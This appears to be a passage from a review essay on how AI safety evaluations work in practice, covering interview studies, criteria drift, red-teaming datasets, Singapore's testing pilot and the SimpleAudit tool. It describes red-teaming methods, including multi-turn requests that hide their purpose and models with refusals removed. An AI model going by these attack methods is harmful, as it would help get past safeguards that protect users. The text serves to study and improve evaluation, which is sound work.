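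The same level of agreement can fit either reading. Suppose that 100 raters, 50 from each of two communities, judge a joke about arranged marriage, and half of them call it harmful:

| | If raters are guessing | If the communities disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters in community A who object | 50% | 90% |
| Raters in community B who object | 50% | 10% |
| Raters who give the same answer a week later | 50% | 95% |

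A benchmark maker who looks only at overall agreement can't tell whether raters are guessing or their communities disagree. To find out, she would have to record where the raters come from and ask some of them again later. If they are guessing, she should write a clearer rule or train them better. If their communities disagree, she should report both views, or say whose view the benchmark adopts and why. Group discussion might produce agreement in both cases, so high agreement afterwards wouldn't show whether the raters had understood the rule or given in to the majority.

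The two readings are easier to reconcile when raters apply a written policy, as they do for AILuminate. If raters disagree about whether a reply breaks the policy, either someone has misread the policy or it is unclear. People may still disagree about whether it is the right policy, but the raters' labels can't settle that.

Li and colleagues note that benchmark makers often exclude borderline items by requiring a minimum level of agreement among annotators. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may also remove the items that people in different products or countries would judge differently. The score could then overstate how well the model's safe behaviour carries over between deployments.

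### Feedback from deployment

To address these problems, Li and colleagues propose the bricolage described earlier. Evaluators might start from a theory of harm, but they would keep revising the evaluation as they learn from a deployed system. Public benchmarks would remain, and their makers would rely on regular signals from real use to decide when to revise or retire them. Companies may not share these signals directly, so the researchers suggest that a body like NIST could collect them. They also ask companies to publish general descriptions of their internal evaluations.

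This proposal would help the developer who lost interest because he heard nothing back, but it would complicate the comparisons that people value most in benchmarks. If the test changes every few months, a higher score may mean that the model is safer or that the new items are easier. A developer could keep some old items in each version to link the scores, but those items would be the most likely to leak into training data. The researchers don't test their proposal, and five interviews are too few to show that it would work better than updating a standard benchmark on a fixed schedule.

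### What the interviews can and cannot show

| | Hardy and colleagues | Harvey and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Subject | Benchmarks of all kinds | Instruments for representational harms | Safety benchmarks |
| Use of public measures | Everyone compared models with them | No instrument had more than two users | Those in industry did not use them on deployed systems |
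| Main explanation for limited use | Scores don't show whether a model is good enough | Instruments don't fit, or practical obstacles prevent their use | Benchmarks get no feedback from deployment |

All three studies suggest that some practitioners find public benchmark scores insufficient for decisions about real products, for reasons other than ignorance or convenience. In each study, people wanted tests that better reflected their own users, and had built or used internal ones. Because the interviews took place in different years and covered different kinds of benchmark, the complaint is less likely to be about only one bad test.

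The studies agree less on whether scores are useful for choosing a model. Comparison was the only use of scores that everyone in the largest study accepted. But *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that people in journalism seldom used existing benchmarks even to choose a model for a task, and instead tried models on their own work. Comparing two versions of one model is easier than choosing between models for a newsroom, because much more stays the same.

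The researchers also favour different remedies. Harvey and colleagues want benchmark makers to start with a precise definition, while Li and colleagues think this top-down method responds too slowly to what happens after release. A team can combine the two approaches by starting with a definition and recording each later change. But the approaches conflict when the team has to decide whether an unexpected complaint falls outside the definition or is a reason to change it.

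The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Even if five randomly chosen developers all gave the same answer, the true share who would give it could be as low as about 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. These participants were not randomly chosen, which is a bigger problem. If only 20% of practitioners had trouble with public benchmarks, but they were ten times as likely as the others to agree to an interview, they would make up about 71% of the participants. Harvey and colleagues stopped when several interviews in a row had revealed no new kind of challenge, which is a sensible way to collect a range of problems but doesn't measure how many people have them.

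A larger study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), covered evaluation in general rather than safety in particular. It examined 20 AI agents in detail and found that 15 of the teams evaluated theirs without any benchmark, meaning a prepared set of tasks with expected outputs. The other five had built their own. In the accompanying survey, 74% of respondents relied on people to check the results, but only 31 people answered that question. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks, and they warn against treating such figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

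Self-reports have other weaknesses. Interviewees may want to seem careful, and saying they built a test for their own users sounds more careful than saying they chose a model from a public ranking. They may also forget how much a public score influenced them. For example, a team that tested three models thoroughly on its own data could have first used a leaderboard to rule out all the others.

The interviews also can't establish that internal evaluations are better. Participants believed that theirs were more relevant, but none of the three studies compared an internal test with a public one on the same system and then counted failures after release. Public documents don't establish it either. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored how much detail published reports give about bias, privacy and five other social impacts, on a scale from 0 for nothing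 to 3 for a full account. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap is partly due to the method, because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for these topics, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out.

Those scores measure what developers publish, and a company may test thoroughly without publishing the results. But one developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. An internal evaluation can therefore fit a product closely and still leave out a harm that affects users more than the company.

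## How evaluation teams reach a judgement

A team that distrusts public scores still has to decide whether its own product is good enough, and usually starts by having someone type questions into it. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 about how they get from there to a decision. The participants were researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, in organisations of fewer than five people to more than 500. Most used other companies' models to build products, such as a tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients.

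The evaluation teams assessed whole products, and safety was only part of what they looked for. They used many of the same methods to find safety problems, such as a wrong word in a clinical report, and other flaws, such as a dull story in an educational app.

| Activity | Participants (of 19) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal first checks ("vibe checks") | 12 | Trying to provoke errors in an early version |
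| User feedback | 17 | Watching people think aloud as they use the product |
| Continuing expert review | 15 | Lawyers checking legal answers |
| Automated tests | 13 | Asking another model whether an answer matches its sources |
| Turning impressions into criteria | 14 | Spelling out what "appropriate" means |
| Choosing metrics | 14 | Picking one number that managers can follow |
| Making methods reusable | 11 | Building an internal test platform |
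| Securing agreement inside the organisation | 13 | Holding a workshop on what to measure |
| Recording methods and decisions | 6 | Writing cards that define each metric |
| Arguing for time and money | 10 | Making the case for evaluation to managers |

### First impressions

In a vibe check, the evaluator tries out the system without a fixed procedure and judges the replies by gut feeling. Most participants found it hard to say exactly what they did. One exception was a designer building a creative-writing assistant. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each line would sound like a real person if she said it aloud, and recorded a mark out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. She kept systematic records, but based every mark on her own taste. A data scientist who made tools for law enforcement used his first look to decide what to examine. He then generated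 many more replies with different models and settings, and gave them to users to rate.

A vibe check finds common faults quickly but is poor at finding rare ones. If a product fails in 1% of conversations, someone who reads 30 independent conversations has about a 74% chance of seeing no failure at all:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

People can also read too much into the failures they see. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people new to writing prompts abandoned potentially good ones because of a single failure.

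User feedback is a check on the evaluator's own taste, but six participants doubted the value of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A legal answer can go wrong in several ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Some teams added a menu of reasons for dissatisfaction, and others watched people use the product. A researcher working on voice controls for cars described sessions in which the engineers thought an odd response was a bug but the user was delighted with it.

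A user's approval can be a sign that a response is unsafe. Someone who wants to hide skipped meals from her family may give a thumbs-up to a reply that a clinician would fail. This is one reason to consult experts as well, and 15 participants did. Many returned to the same experts throughout development to check whether the product was improving. At one retailer, the team interviewed interior designers, showed them the product, and later had them score its accuracy on a website built for the purpose.

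### From impressions to criteria

Fourteen participants turned such reactions into explicit criteria. For instance, "useful" became "saves money or improves quality". A researcher at an educational company kept a list of what he liked and disliked in the stories his product generated. He gave the list to a language model, which picked out strong and weak passages for him to judge. He found these examples more helpful than numerical scores because he could see what had gone wrong.

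Managers often want a number, though. A data scientist working on content moderation chose the F1 score because it combines two measures in one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the system flags. She thought showing the two separately wouldn't help her colleagues understand the results. But a filter with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1, 72%, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall. The first misses 40% of the harmful posts. The second misses only 10%, but 40% of the posts it flags are harmless. A children's app would probably want the second filter and a news site's comment section might prefer the first, but neither could choose between them using F1 alone.

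Colleagues also have to agree on what they are measuring. A participant who worked on the governance of case-management software held a session to clear this up and found that the designers and product managers meant the user's experience, while the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on "groundedness", which is whether the customer's documents support the answer, because people rejected it least. It is a sensible criterion, but a grounded answer can still be wrong if the document is out of date.

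Evaluators also compete for funding. One designer at a large company said that user tests early in a project matter only as far as they help the project win more funding. A team in that position has a reason to choose tests that make the product look promising, even if nobody intends to mislead.

### Standards that change during grading

Writing a criterion down doesn't settle it, because evaluators often revise it once they start to grade. Shankar and colleagues observed this while studying EvalGen, a tool they built to help developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. It works as follows:

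1. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, such as a length limit or a certain tone. The developer can edit these or write new ones.
2. A language model writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as program code or as instructions for an automated judge.
3. In the meantime, the developer marks some of the outputs as good or bad.
4. EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with the developer's marks and reports how well they agree.

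The tool measures agreement in two ways:

coverage = bad outputs that the check fails ÷ all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that the check fails ÷ all good outputs

Nine people who use language models in commercial products tried EvalGen on a task adapted from a real one. They could start with the criteria or grade some outputs first. Even those who graded first kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and some went back to change earlier marks. They discovered the criteria they needed for grading by doing the grading. The term "criteria drift" comes from this study.

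An invented example shows how drift affects an automatic check. A clinician marks 20 replies from the mental-health chatbot, and the check fails six of the replies she considers bad and three that she considers good. She then decides that cheerful reassurance is a fault and changes her marks from good to bad on four replies that the check had passed.

| | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
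| Replies marked bad | 8 | 12 |
| Replies marked good | 12 | 8 |
| Coverage | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% | 6 ÷ 12 = 50% |
| False failure rate | 3 ÷ 12 = 25% | 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% |

The check and the replies are the same as before, but the check now looks much worse. If the company had also updated the model that week, it could easily have blamed the update.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging some outputs. Their study of nine people using one tool is good evidence that criteria change, but weaker evidence that they must. More experienced evaluators might have foreseen some of the problems, and some marks may have changed only because the evaluators were inconsistent. In a stricter test, experts would write their criteria in advance, and researchers would count how many of the later changes came from faults the experts couldn't reasonably have predicted.

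The conclusion fits the vets in Guerdan and colleagues' study of data scientists, who needed 20 to 30 revisions to define which animals had a disease. It is less convincing for faults that a team can name at the start, such as revealing one patient's records to another. A clinic can write that rule before it sees any replies, and it shouldn't relax the rule because the replies are otherwise appealing.

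### When a bad result leads nowhere

Even a team with settled criteria may not know how to act on its results. Van der Maden and colleagues report that 17 of their 19 participants collected evaluation data but couldn't turn it into specific improvements, a problem they call the results-actionability gap.

Sometimes feedback is too general to act on. One team gave its training chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. Nobody on the team had noticed this, and they accepted that they had to address it. But they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona, reply length or the order of the conversation.

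A precise score can be just as hard to use, because a product combines a model with instructions, settings and often a search through documents. Another participant said a score of 4.6 out of ten is little help if you don't know what caused it. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording whether it helped. If a product has six components with two possible settings each, testing every combination takes 2⁶ = 64 tests, but testing the current version and then each single change takes only seven.

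This is cheap, but it misses changes that work only in combination. Retrieving longer documents may help only if the instructions also tell the model to quote from them. Small tests are also noisy. If a chatbot handles 80% of 50 test conversations well, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

so a rise to 84% after a change could easily be luck.

The researchers also recommend planning the evaluation before building the product. One data scientist did this with system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding hazards. He listed what must not happen, worked out the situations that could lead to it, turned these into requirements, and linked every test to a requirement. A failed test then shows which requirement the product didn't meet, but the team may still have to find which component caused the failure.

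Some of the difficulties van der Maden and colleagues describe lie in acting on results rather than in finding causes. The participant whose team had settled on groundedness asked what would happen if the score came out at 0.5. The best answer she got was that the team would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. The data scientist who analysed hazards said that when evaluators report problems late, colleagues release the product anyway, promise to deal with the problems later, and never invest in fixing them.

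A company can hold back a chatbot that misses signs of suicide risk without knowing why it misses them, as long as people agreed on a limit beforehand and someone has the authority to enforce it. The researchers use one term both for teams that couldn't find the cause of a failure and for teams that hadn't decided what a failure would mean, so their figure of 17 doesn't show how many teams had each problem.

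### Whether informal checks are only a stopgap

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks and similar practices are "necessary adaptations" to language models, not a sign of immaturity, and that researchers should help teams do them more systematically instead of trying to replace them. They cite a study of teams at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort. Earlier researchers mostly regarded manual checking as a burden, or as something to tolerate until better metrics arrived.

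They give four reasons. The models are general, and companies that use them through an API usually can't retrain them for a specific task. The same prompt can produce different replies, and users may legitimately disagree about which is best. Familiar accuracy scores often don't match users' experience of an open-ended conversation. Learning to use a new evaluation tool often takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

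Users disagree about what makes a good reply, and no metric can decide whose view should count. This is a good reason to expect human judgement to have a lasting role. The difficulty of learning new tools is a weaker reason, because they could become easier to learn. Teams might rely on manual checks because they are necessary or because time is short, so the popularity of these checks doesn't help decide the question. Several participants called their own methods unscientific, and most hadn't reached the level of formality they wanted.

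Van der Maden and colleagues, who study how people use technology, acknowledge that their backgrounds affect how they interpret the interviews. In places they make the claim more cautiously, saying that interpretive checks may be necessary in some contexts. That version is reasonable, because someone has to look at a product's replies before the team can know what to measure. But this doesn't mean that person's gut feeling is enough to justify a release.

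### Five tools in one hospital

All of this evidence except the EvalGen study comes from what people said about their work. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) watched managers at a major American hospital evaluate five machine-learning tools. They spent 11 months observing, held more than 40 long interviews and studied documents, according to O'Reilly's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, which outlines the research behind the team's later article for managers.

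All five tools came with high accuracy figures. Their developers had compared the tools' answers with "ground truth", meaning labels from qualified experts that are treated as correct. When the managers tried the tools in practice, none met their expectations. Looking for an explanation, the managers began to question the labels.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem as a difference between know-what and know-how. Know-what is knowledge an expert can state as an answer, such as "no tumour". Know-how is what experts do to cope with uncertainty as they work. To take an invented case, a doctor who can't make sense of a faint shadow on a scan might compare it with last year's scan, read the patient's notes and ask a colleague. If the dataset contains only her verdict on the one image, it leaves out her doubts and the steps that would have resolved them.

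Uncertain labels make an accuracy figure less informative. Suppose that a tool gives yes-or-no answers that match the experts' labels 90% of the time, and that 80% of the labels are right. The tool's reported accuracy is 90%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if it disagrees with the labels only where they are right, to 90%, if it disagrees only where they are wrong.

A local benchmark might not have helped, because labels from the hospital's own doctors for isolated images could have been just as uncertain. Trying out the tools revealed the problem because the managers could compare the tools with what doctors do in practice. This supports Suchman's older claim, in her work on plans, that people discover some relevant details only as they act. But the study covers one hospital and tools that gave narrower answers than a chatbot does. A disappointing trial can also have other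 causes, such as patients who differ from those in the developer's data.

### What red teamers leave out of their prompts

A hospital can try out a diagnostic tool under supervision, but a team worried about bomb instructions can't wait for ordinary users to ask for them, so it uses red teaming. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people about adversarial datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to make a model behave badly. Twelve had created their own dataset and ten had reused existing ones.

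People who reuse a dataset usually adopt its definition of harm too. Several participants took prompts from the widely used datasets AdvBench or BeaverTails, and so kept their categories. Automated filters can narrow the definition further. One participant used OpenAI's moderation tool to find attacks in recorded conversations, then kept only the prompts whose replies another filter, Llama Guard, classed as harmful. This excluded any attack that either tool missed, and nothing in the finished dataset would show the omission.

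Creating a dataset from scratch gives a team more control, but the team still has to decide what to include. One team testing for prejudice collected examples of stigma by asking people and reading research, then kept the ones that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Users elsewhere may face prejudices that aren't on that list.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that red teamers often overlook the setting, the kind of interaction and the users at risk. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked only with single messages. One of the others described requests that a model refuses when asked directly but answers after several turns that hide the purpose. Participants mostly had no particular group of users in mind, such as teenagers or older people. None had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming, although one said that only a specialist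 could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

These omissions affect the usual measure of red teaming:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks × 100%

Evaluators can disagree about what counts as a successful attack. If a model responds to a request for bomb instructions with fictional ones that couldn't work, some evaluators would count the attack as successful because the model went along with it, and others wouldn't because nobody could use the reply. The success rate also depends on the choice of prompts. One participant complained that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails were rewordings of one another. In a set of 100 prompts made from 20 requests in five wordings each, a model that fails on every wording of one request has an attack success rate of 5%. A model that fails on one wording of each of five requests has the same rate,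 even though its failures are more widespread.

The participants' goals partly explain this. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through all possible prompts for ones that work, so they cared more about new methods of attack than about realistic users. One participant did start by asking what the application was for, since an insurer's chatbot calls for different attacks from other products. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part. The findings are therefore a better guide to public datasets than to red teaming inside companies, much of which is confidential. A company that borrows such a dataset will probably have to add the context itself.

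### Who can stop a release

Red teamers who choose realistic attacks can still have little influence inside an organisation. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before release. Fixing a serious fault at that stage may mean redesigning the product.

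Red teamers often work against a blue team, which defends the system. One contractor said that, on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team was testing weather-prediction software and paused the sensors connected to the AI system. When it became clear that the defenders couldn't fix the underlying fault, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. In both cases, the evaluators had found something important about the product that people with more authority didn't want to hear.

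Other organisations tested only what regulators would check. One expert who helped to test a government body's chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot could pass this test and still use ordinary words to encourage someone to stop eating. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company didn't want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least", since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

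The case for local evaluation relies on the evaluator's knowledge of a setting, but that knowledge, or confidence in it, sometimes narrowed the search for faults. One participant said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the faults that this training suggests, which the defenders have already prepared for. Another participant's manager told him to ignore attacks already described online, assuming the engineers had fixed them. If nobody tests that assumption, the team could miss an old attack that still works.

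A company that made a therapy chatbot had psychologists help design it, but users became impatient with the long questionnaires that clinicians normally give, so the team shortened them. The team was unlikely to discover this impatience without watching people use the chatbot. It would still have to show that the short versions detect distress as well as the originals do. When someone showed signs of distress during testing, the company contacted them and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

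The red teamers were often junior. On one government project, six of them faced 17 senior engineers, and on another the whole red team was four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at harmful material. The engineer at the online retailer said that managers gradually moved the work of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to leave.

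Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social media and personal referrals, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The managers and defenders might have given different accounts of the same disputes. The keyword lists also reflect Chinese regulation. The interviews can't establish how often product managers press red teamers to let the defenders win, but they do show that testing a system where it is used can fail for reasons unrelated to measurement. Product managers can't put that pressure on the makers of a public benchmark, though public benchmarks have many other faults.

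These interview studies are a poor guide to how the developers of the most advanced models decide whether to release them. Van der Maden and colleagues chose people who build on existing models over people who develop them, and most of the red teamers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were students. In *Beyond Templates*, De Miguel Velazquez (2025) proposes a survey and interviews that would prioritise people who design and run safety evaluations. She wants to learn how their experience, their employers and the media shape what they regard as harm, and expects it will be hard to get access to enough of them.

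## Whether local judgement can be checked and reused

Companies that test their own products by their own standards usually keep the results to themselves, so a clinic considering a mental-health chatbot can't tell whether it was evaluated carefully. Some of this secrecy protects users' private conversations or keeps test prompts out of training data, but it also lets a company hide that its test questions were easy.

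Bringing in an outside tester only partly helps others check a local safety judgement. In 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, paired 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each organisation decided which risks mattered most. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the organisers did not seek access to the test results, so the public learned how the firms tested the applications but not how safe the applications were.

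### Five things that could travel

Suppose that the company's chatbot passes its test and an insurer wants to offer its customers something similar. The insurer could reuse up to five parts of the evaluation:

| Part | The company's version |
| --- | --- |
| Verdict | "Safe enough to release" |
| Test items | 300 messages based on what users write |
| Criteria | A reply to a disclosure of self-harm must offer the crisis line |
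| Procedure | Clinicians write the items, two of them mark each reply, and a third settles disagreements |
| Evaluator's skill | A nurse recognises that "I'm just tired" may mean something worse |

The verdict is the hardest part to reuse. Singapore AISI considers whole-system test results hard to compare across deployments because they depend so much on context. For example, the insurer may have older customers, a different model or no crisis line.

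Test items are easier to reuse when two deployments face much the same risk. IMDA's voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) recommends AILuminate to test for content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context. IMDA is developing separate benchmarks for Singapore and Southeast Asia. The kit lists no general benchmark for biased decisions or data leaks, because these depend on what the application decides and which records it can access. Testers can still reuse the wording of known attacks to target their own data.

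Written criteria are easy to copy but may leave the important decision to the reader. In *FAB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for semiconductor manufacturing, an open-ended answer earns 9 or 10 out of 10 for completeness if it "addresses all key aspects thoroughly". Another factory could adopt this wording, but its evaluator would still have to know which aspects are key. A numerical criterion can have a similar gap. In the Singapore pilot, the maker of a tool for screening job candidates measured bias with impact ratios:

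impact ratio = share of one group that the tool selects ÷ share of the comparison group that it selects

If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75. Any employer can do this calculation, but whether 0.75 is acceptable depends partly on local law.

Some testers publish their procedures for others to reuse. The testing firm Resaro examined Singapore Airlines' search assistant together with IMDA, and Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* offers the method as a reference for similar products. Other teams can reuse the method, but only their results could show that it works elsewhere.

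Evaluators also carry testing skills from one deployment to the next. In the pilot, the firm AIDX tested three applications, and PwC and Resaro tested two each. But these skills don't replace knowledge of the setting. A firm that has tested a bank's chatbot still needs a nurse's help to test a hospital's. AI Verify Foundation reports that the pilot strongly confirmed the need for human experts at every stage.

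### A Norwegian test without labels

A Norwegian public agency may want to choose the safest of several models for a chatbot but find no suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare the models when there are no expert labels to check the scores against.

Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses three language models. An auditor plays the user and probes for faults, the target (the model under test) replies, and a judge grades the conversation from 0 for the most severe failure to 4 for the safest result. The overall score is

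score = 100 × sum of grades ÷ (4 × number of scenarios)

A model that gets a 3 in each of 36 scenarios scores 75. A model that gets a 4 in 27 scenarios and a 0 in the other nine also scores 75, although it fails severely in a quarter of the scenarios. SimpleAudit therefore also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0.

Gautam and colleagues check whether the scores respond to a known difference in safety, depend mainly on the target, and stay stable when they repeat the test. They can't check whether the grades are correct because there are no labels.

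For the known difference, they compared ordinary models with "abliterated" copies, the same models with their tendency to refuse removed. With the larger auditors and judges, the probability that a run of the ordinary model would score higher than a run of its altered copy was between 0.89 and 1.00, where 0.5 would be chance. This is a fairly easy difference to detect, because an agency normally has to choose between models that all refuse some requests.

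To see what the scores depend on, the researchers varied the target, auditor and judge and calculated for each

partial η² = variation due to that factor ÷ (variation due to that factor + unexplained variation)

The result was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These values needn't add up to 1. The target mattered most, as it should, but the altered models contributed to its lead. For ordinary models only, the figures were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69, and the confidence intervals for the target and the auditor overlapped slightly. A different auditor could therefore change an agency's results considerably.

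The evidence on stability is weaker than it looks. For ordinary models, a single run typically differed by 8.3 points from the average of ten runs, while an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9 points. But those nine came from the same ten, so the two averages were bound to be close. If the runs are independent, an average of ten would typically still differ from the long-run average by about

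8.3 ÷ √10 ≈ 2.6 points

That is accurate enough to detect a difference of 14 points between two models, but not a difference of one.

The method can also fail because of the models that run it. The smallest judge rated 44% of the failures that GPT-5 graded as severe as either minor or passes, compared with about 10% for the two largest local judges. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with people. An auditor that is too weak doesn't probe hard enough to expose faults, while one that is too strong makes even the safer models fail, which hides the differences between models. An agency comparing models therefore needs an auditor suited to their abilities, although a red team would want the strongest attacker it can get.

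Gautam and colleagues then compared two families of models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Borealis's score | Difference from Gemma in points | Difference in critical rate in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.6 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 27.9 | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12 | 42.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27 | 43.7 | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis did better than Gemma overall at every size, although the gap between the smallest models could be noise. But in the language category, its critical rate was higher at three of the four sizes. The largest Borealis model passed only 21.7% of the scenarios and failed severely in 15.3%, or five or six per run. An agency could use these results to narrow its choice, but they don't justify releasing either model, and Gautam and colleagues don't claim they do.

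To find out whether the three checks work for other tools, the researchers applied them to Petri, which Anthropic built to discover unwanted behaviour. Petri gives scores on 38 dimensions. One of these, "concerning", passed all three checks and some others failed, so the checks can reject a measure as well as accept one. Because the scenarios and models were the same as before, this shows that the procedure transfers to another tool, but not whether it transfers to another deployment. The researchers have not yet compared the scores with human judgement.

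### Factory workers as evaluators

Passing the three checks doesn't make a set of scenarios relevant, so someone who knows the setting still has to choose them. In *It Doesn’t Know Anything About my Work*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues involved workers who use an AI assistant in manufacturing in its evaluation, drawing on what the workers knew from doing the job. Watkins and colleagues call this participatory benchmarking and report that it gave a more nuanced assessment of the model's performance and helped to improve the system step by step.

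In an invented case, a machine jams and the assistant tells the operator to restart it, as the manual recommends. An engineer marks the answer correct, but the operator knows that restarting this particular machine ruins the batch. If the team adds her objection to the test, the next version of the assistant will be tested on it even when she isn't there.

*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) describes another factory project, which recorded how operators handle problems under seven headings: symptoms, machine part, problem type, location, current task, solution and root cause. A second factory could reuse these headings but would have to fill them in with its own faults. Similarly, *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* describes a benchmark that was based on a factory's own documents and problem reports because general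 benchmarks may not cover the terms and concepts used there.

Involving workers doesn't settle who sets the standard. In the project with the seven headings, managers wanted higher production, shorter training and closer adherence to standard procedures, and the researchers involved operators throughout development and evaluation. If an operator's workaround conflicts with the official procedure, someone has to decide which answer the test counts as correct. The workaround may be an improvement or a dangerous habit. A factory could check the workers' assessments against later results, such as repair times and repeated faults.

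### What Singapore standardises

IMDA's Starter Kit offers a common procedure for many kinds of application. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, the draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attacks. Version 1.0, published in January 2026, adds biased decisions. It divides testing into three steps:

| Step | What IMDA provides | What the tester or organisation decides |
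| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | Five common risks and advice on setting thresholds | Which risks apply, how much to test and what result is good enough |
| Test | Methods for testing the whole application and its parts, and some public benchmarks | The prompts, the measures and who or what marks the replies |
| Assess | Guidance on analysing results and repeating tests | What to fix and whether to release |

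Testing an application's parts can reveal faults that don't show in a good final answer. For example, an application may retrieve the wrong documents but still answer correctly, then fail on the next question. IMDA also advises testers to repeat at least some tests and to have people check a sample of an automated judge's verdicts.

IMDA says that no universal baseline can apply to all applications, so each organisation must set its own. The AI Verify Foundation's testing toolkit nevertheless includes a ready-made test for data disclosure that gives an overall rating from A to E, as described in *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. A buyer could easily mistake an A for a general verdict, but a generic test can't cover the particular records that a company's application can access.

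The advice on sample size needs similar care. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If an application passes all 50, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. IMDA also says that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That is too optimistic. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

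1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

Much of the work in the pilot that informed the kit remained local. Testers used simulated unusual cases for ten applications, product-specific test data for nine, red teaming for seven and standard benchmarks for only five. Some testers combined several methods. Benchmarks were useful for general risks such as toxic content, but not for checking answers against an organisation's own documents.

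The priorities differed too. A customer-service chatbot in Malaysia had to avoid offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. A tool that summarises medical reports had to extract facts correctly and recommend the right follow-up for each patient. At Changi Airport, testers also measured how often the assistant refused questions it should have answered. The firms followed one broad procedure in all these cases, which is good evidence that it is workable. Without the results or later failure rates, the pilot can't show that the testing made the products safer.

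### When a test is designed to pass

A team can follow every step of a procedure and still avoid the most important question. For example, a team testing a mental-health chatbot could run thousands of attacks and never ask whether a person in crisis reaches a counsellor. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends asking "What does good look like?" at the start of a project and saying what the system must never do. It also warns that red teaming becomes performative if nobody tracks the findings and fixes the faults.

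A team can also get the result it wants by choosing which tests to report. Suppose that a chatbot fails in 10% of conversations and the company's limit is 5%. In a random sample of 100 conversations, the chatbot has about a 6% chance of failing five times or fewer and so passing by luck. If the company draws ten such samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%:

1 − 0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.45

An outsider who sees only the passing sample cannot know about the others. The company could reach the same result more gradually by dropping prompts it considers unfair until few failures remain. Criteria drift makes this hard to police because some changes to a test are honest corrections. A dated record of the original limit, each change and the reason for it would help a reviewer judge which changes were honest.

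Outsiders could also repeat the test, because SimpleAudit's code, scenarios and settings are public. If an agency used a weak auditor to get a flattering score, another group could run the same scenarios with a stronger auditor and publish the result. Gautam and colleagues also want the organisation that maintains such a tool to be independent of the companies whose models it compares. For tests based on private conversations, a company could let an outside reviewer work on the company's computers. The reviewer could add test items the company hadn't seen, so that it couldn't prepare for every item.

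### Shared reporting formats

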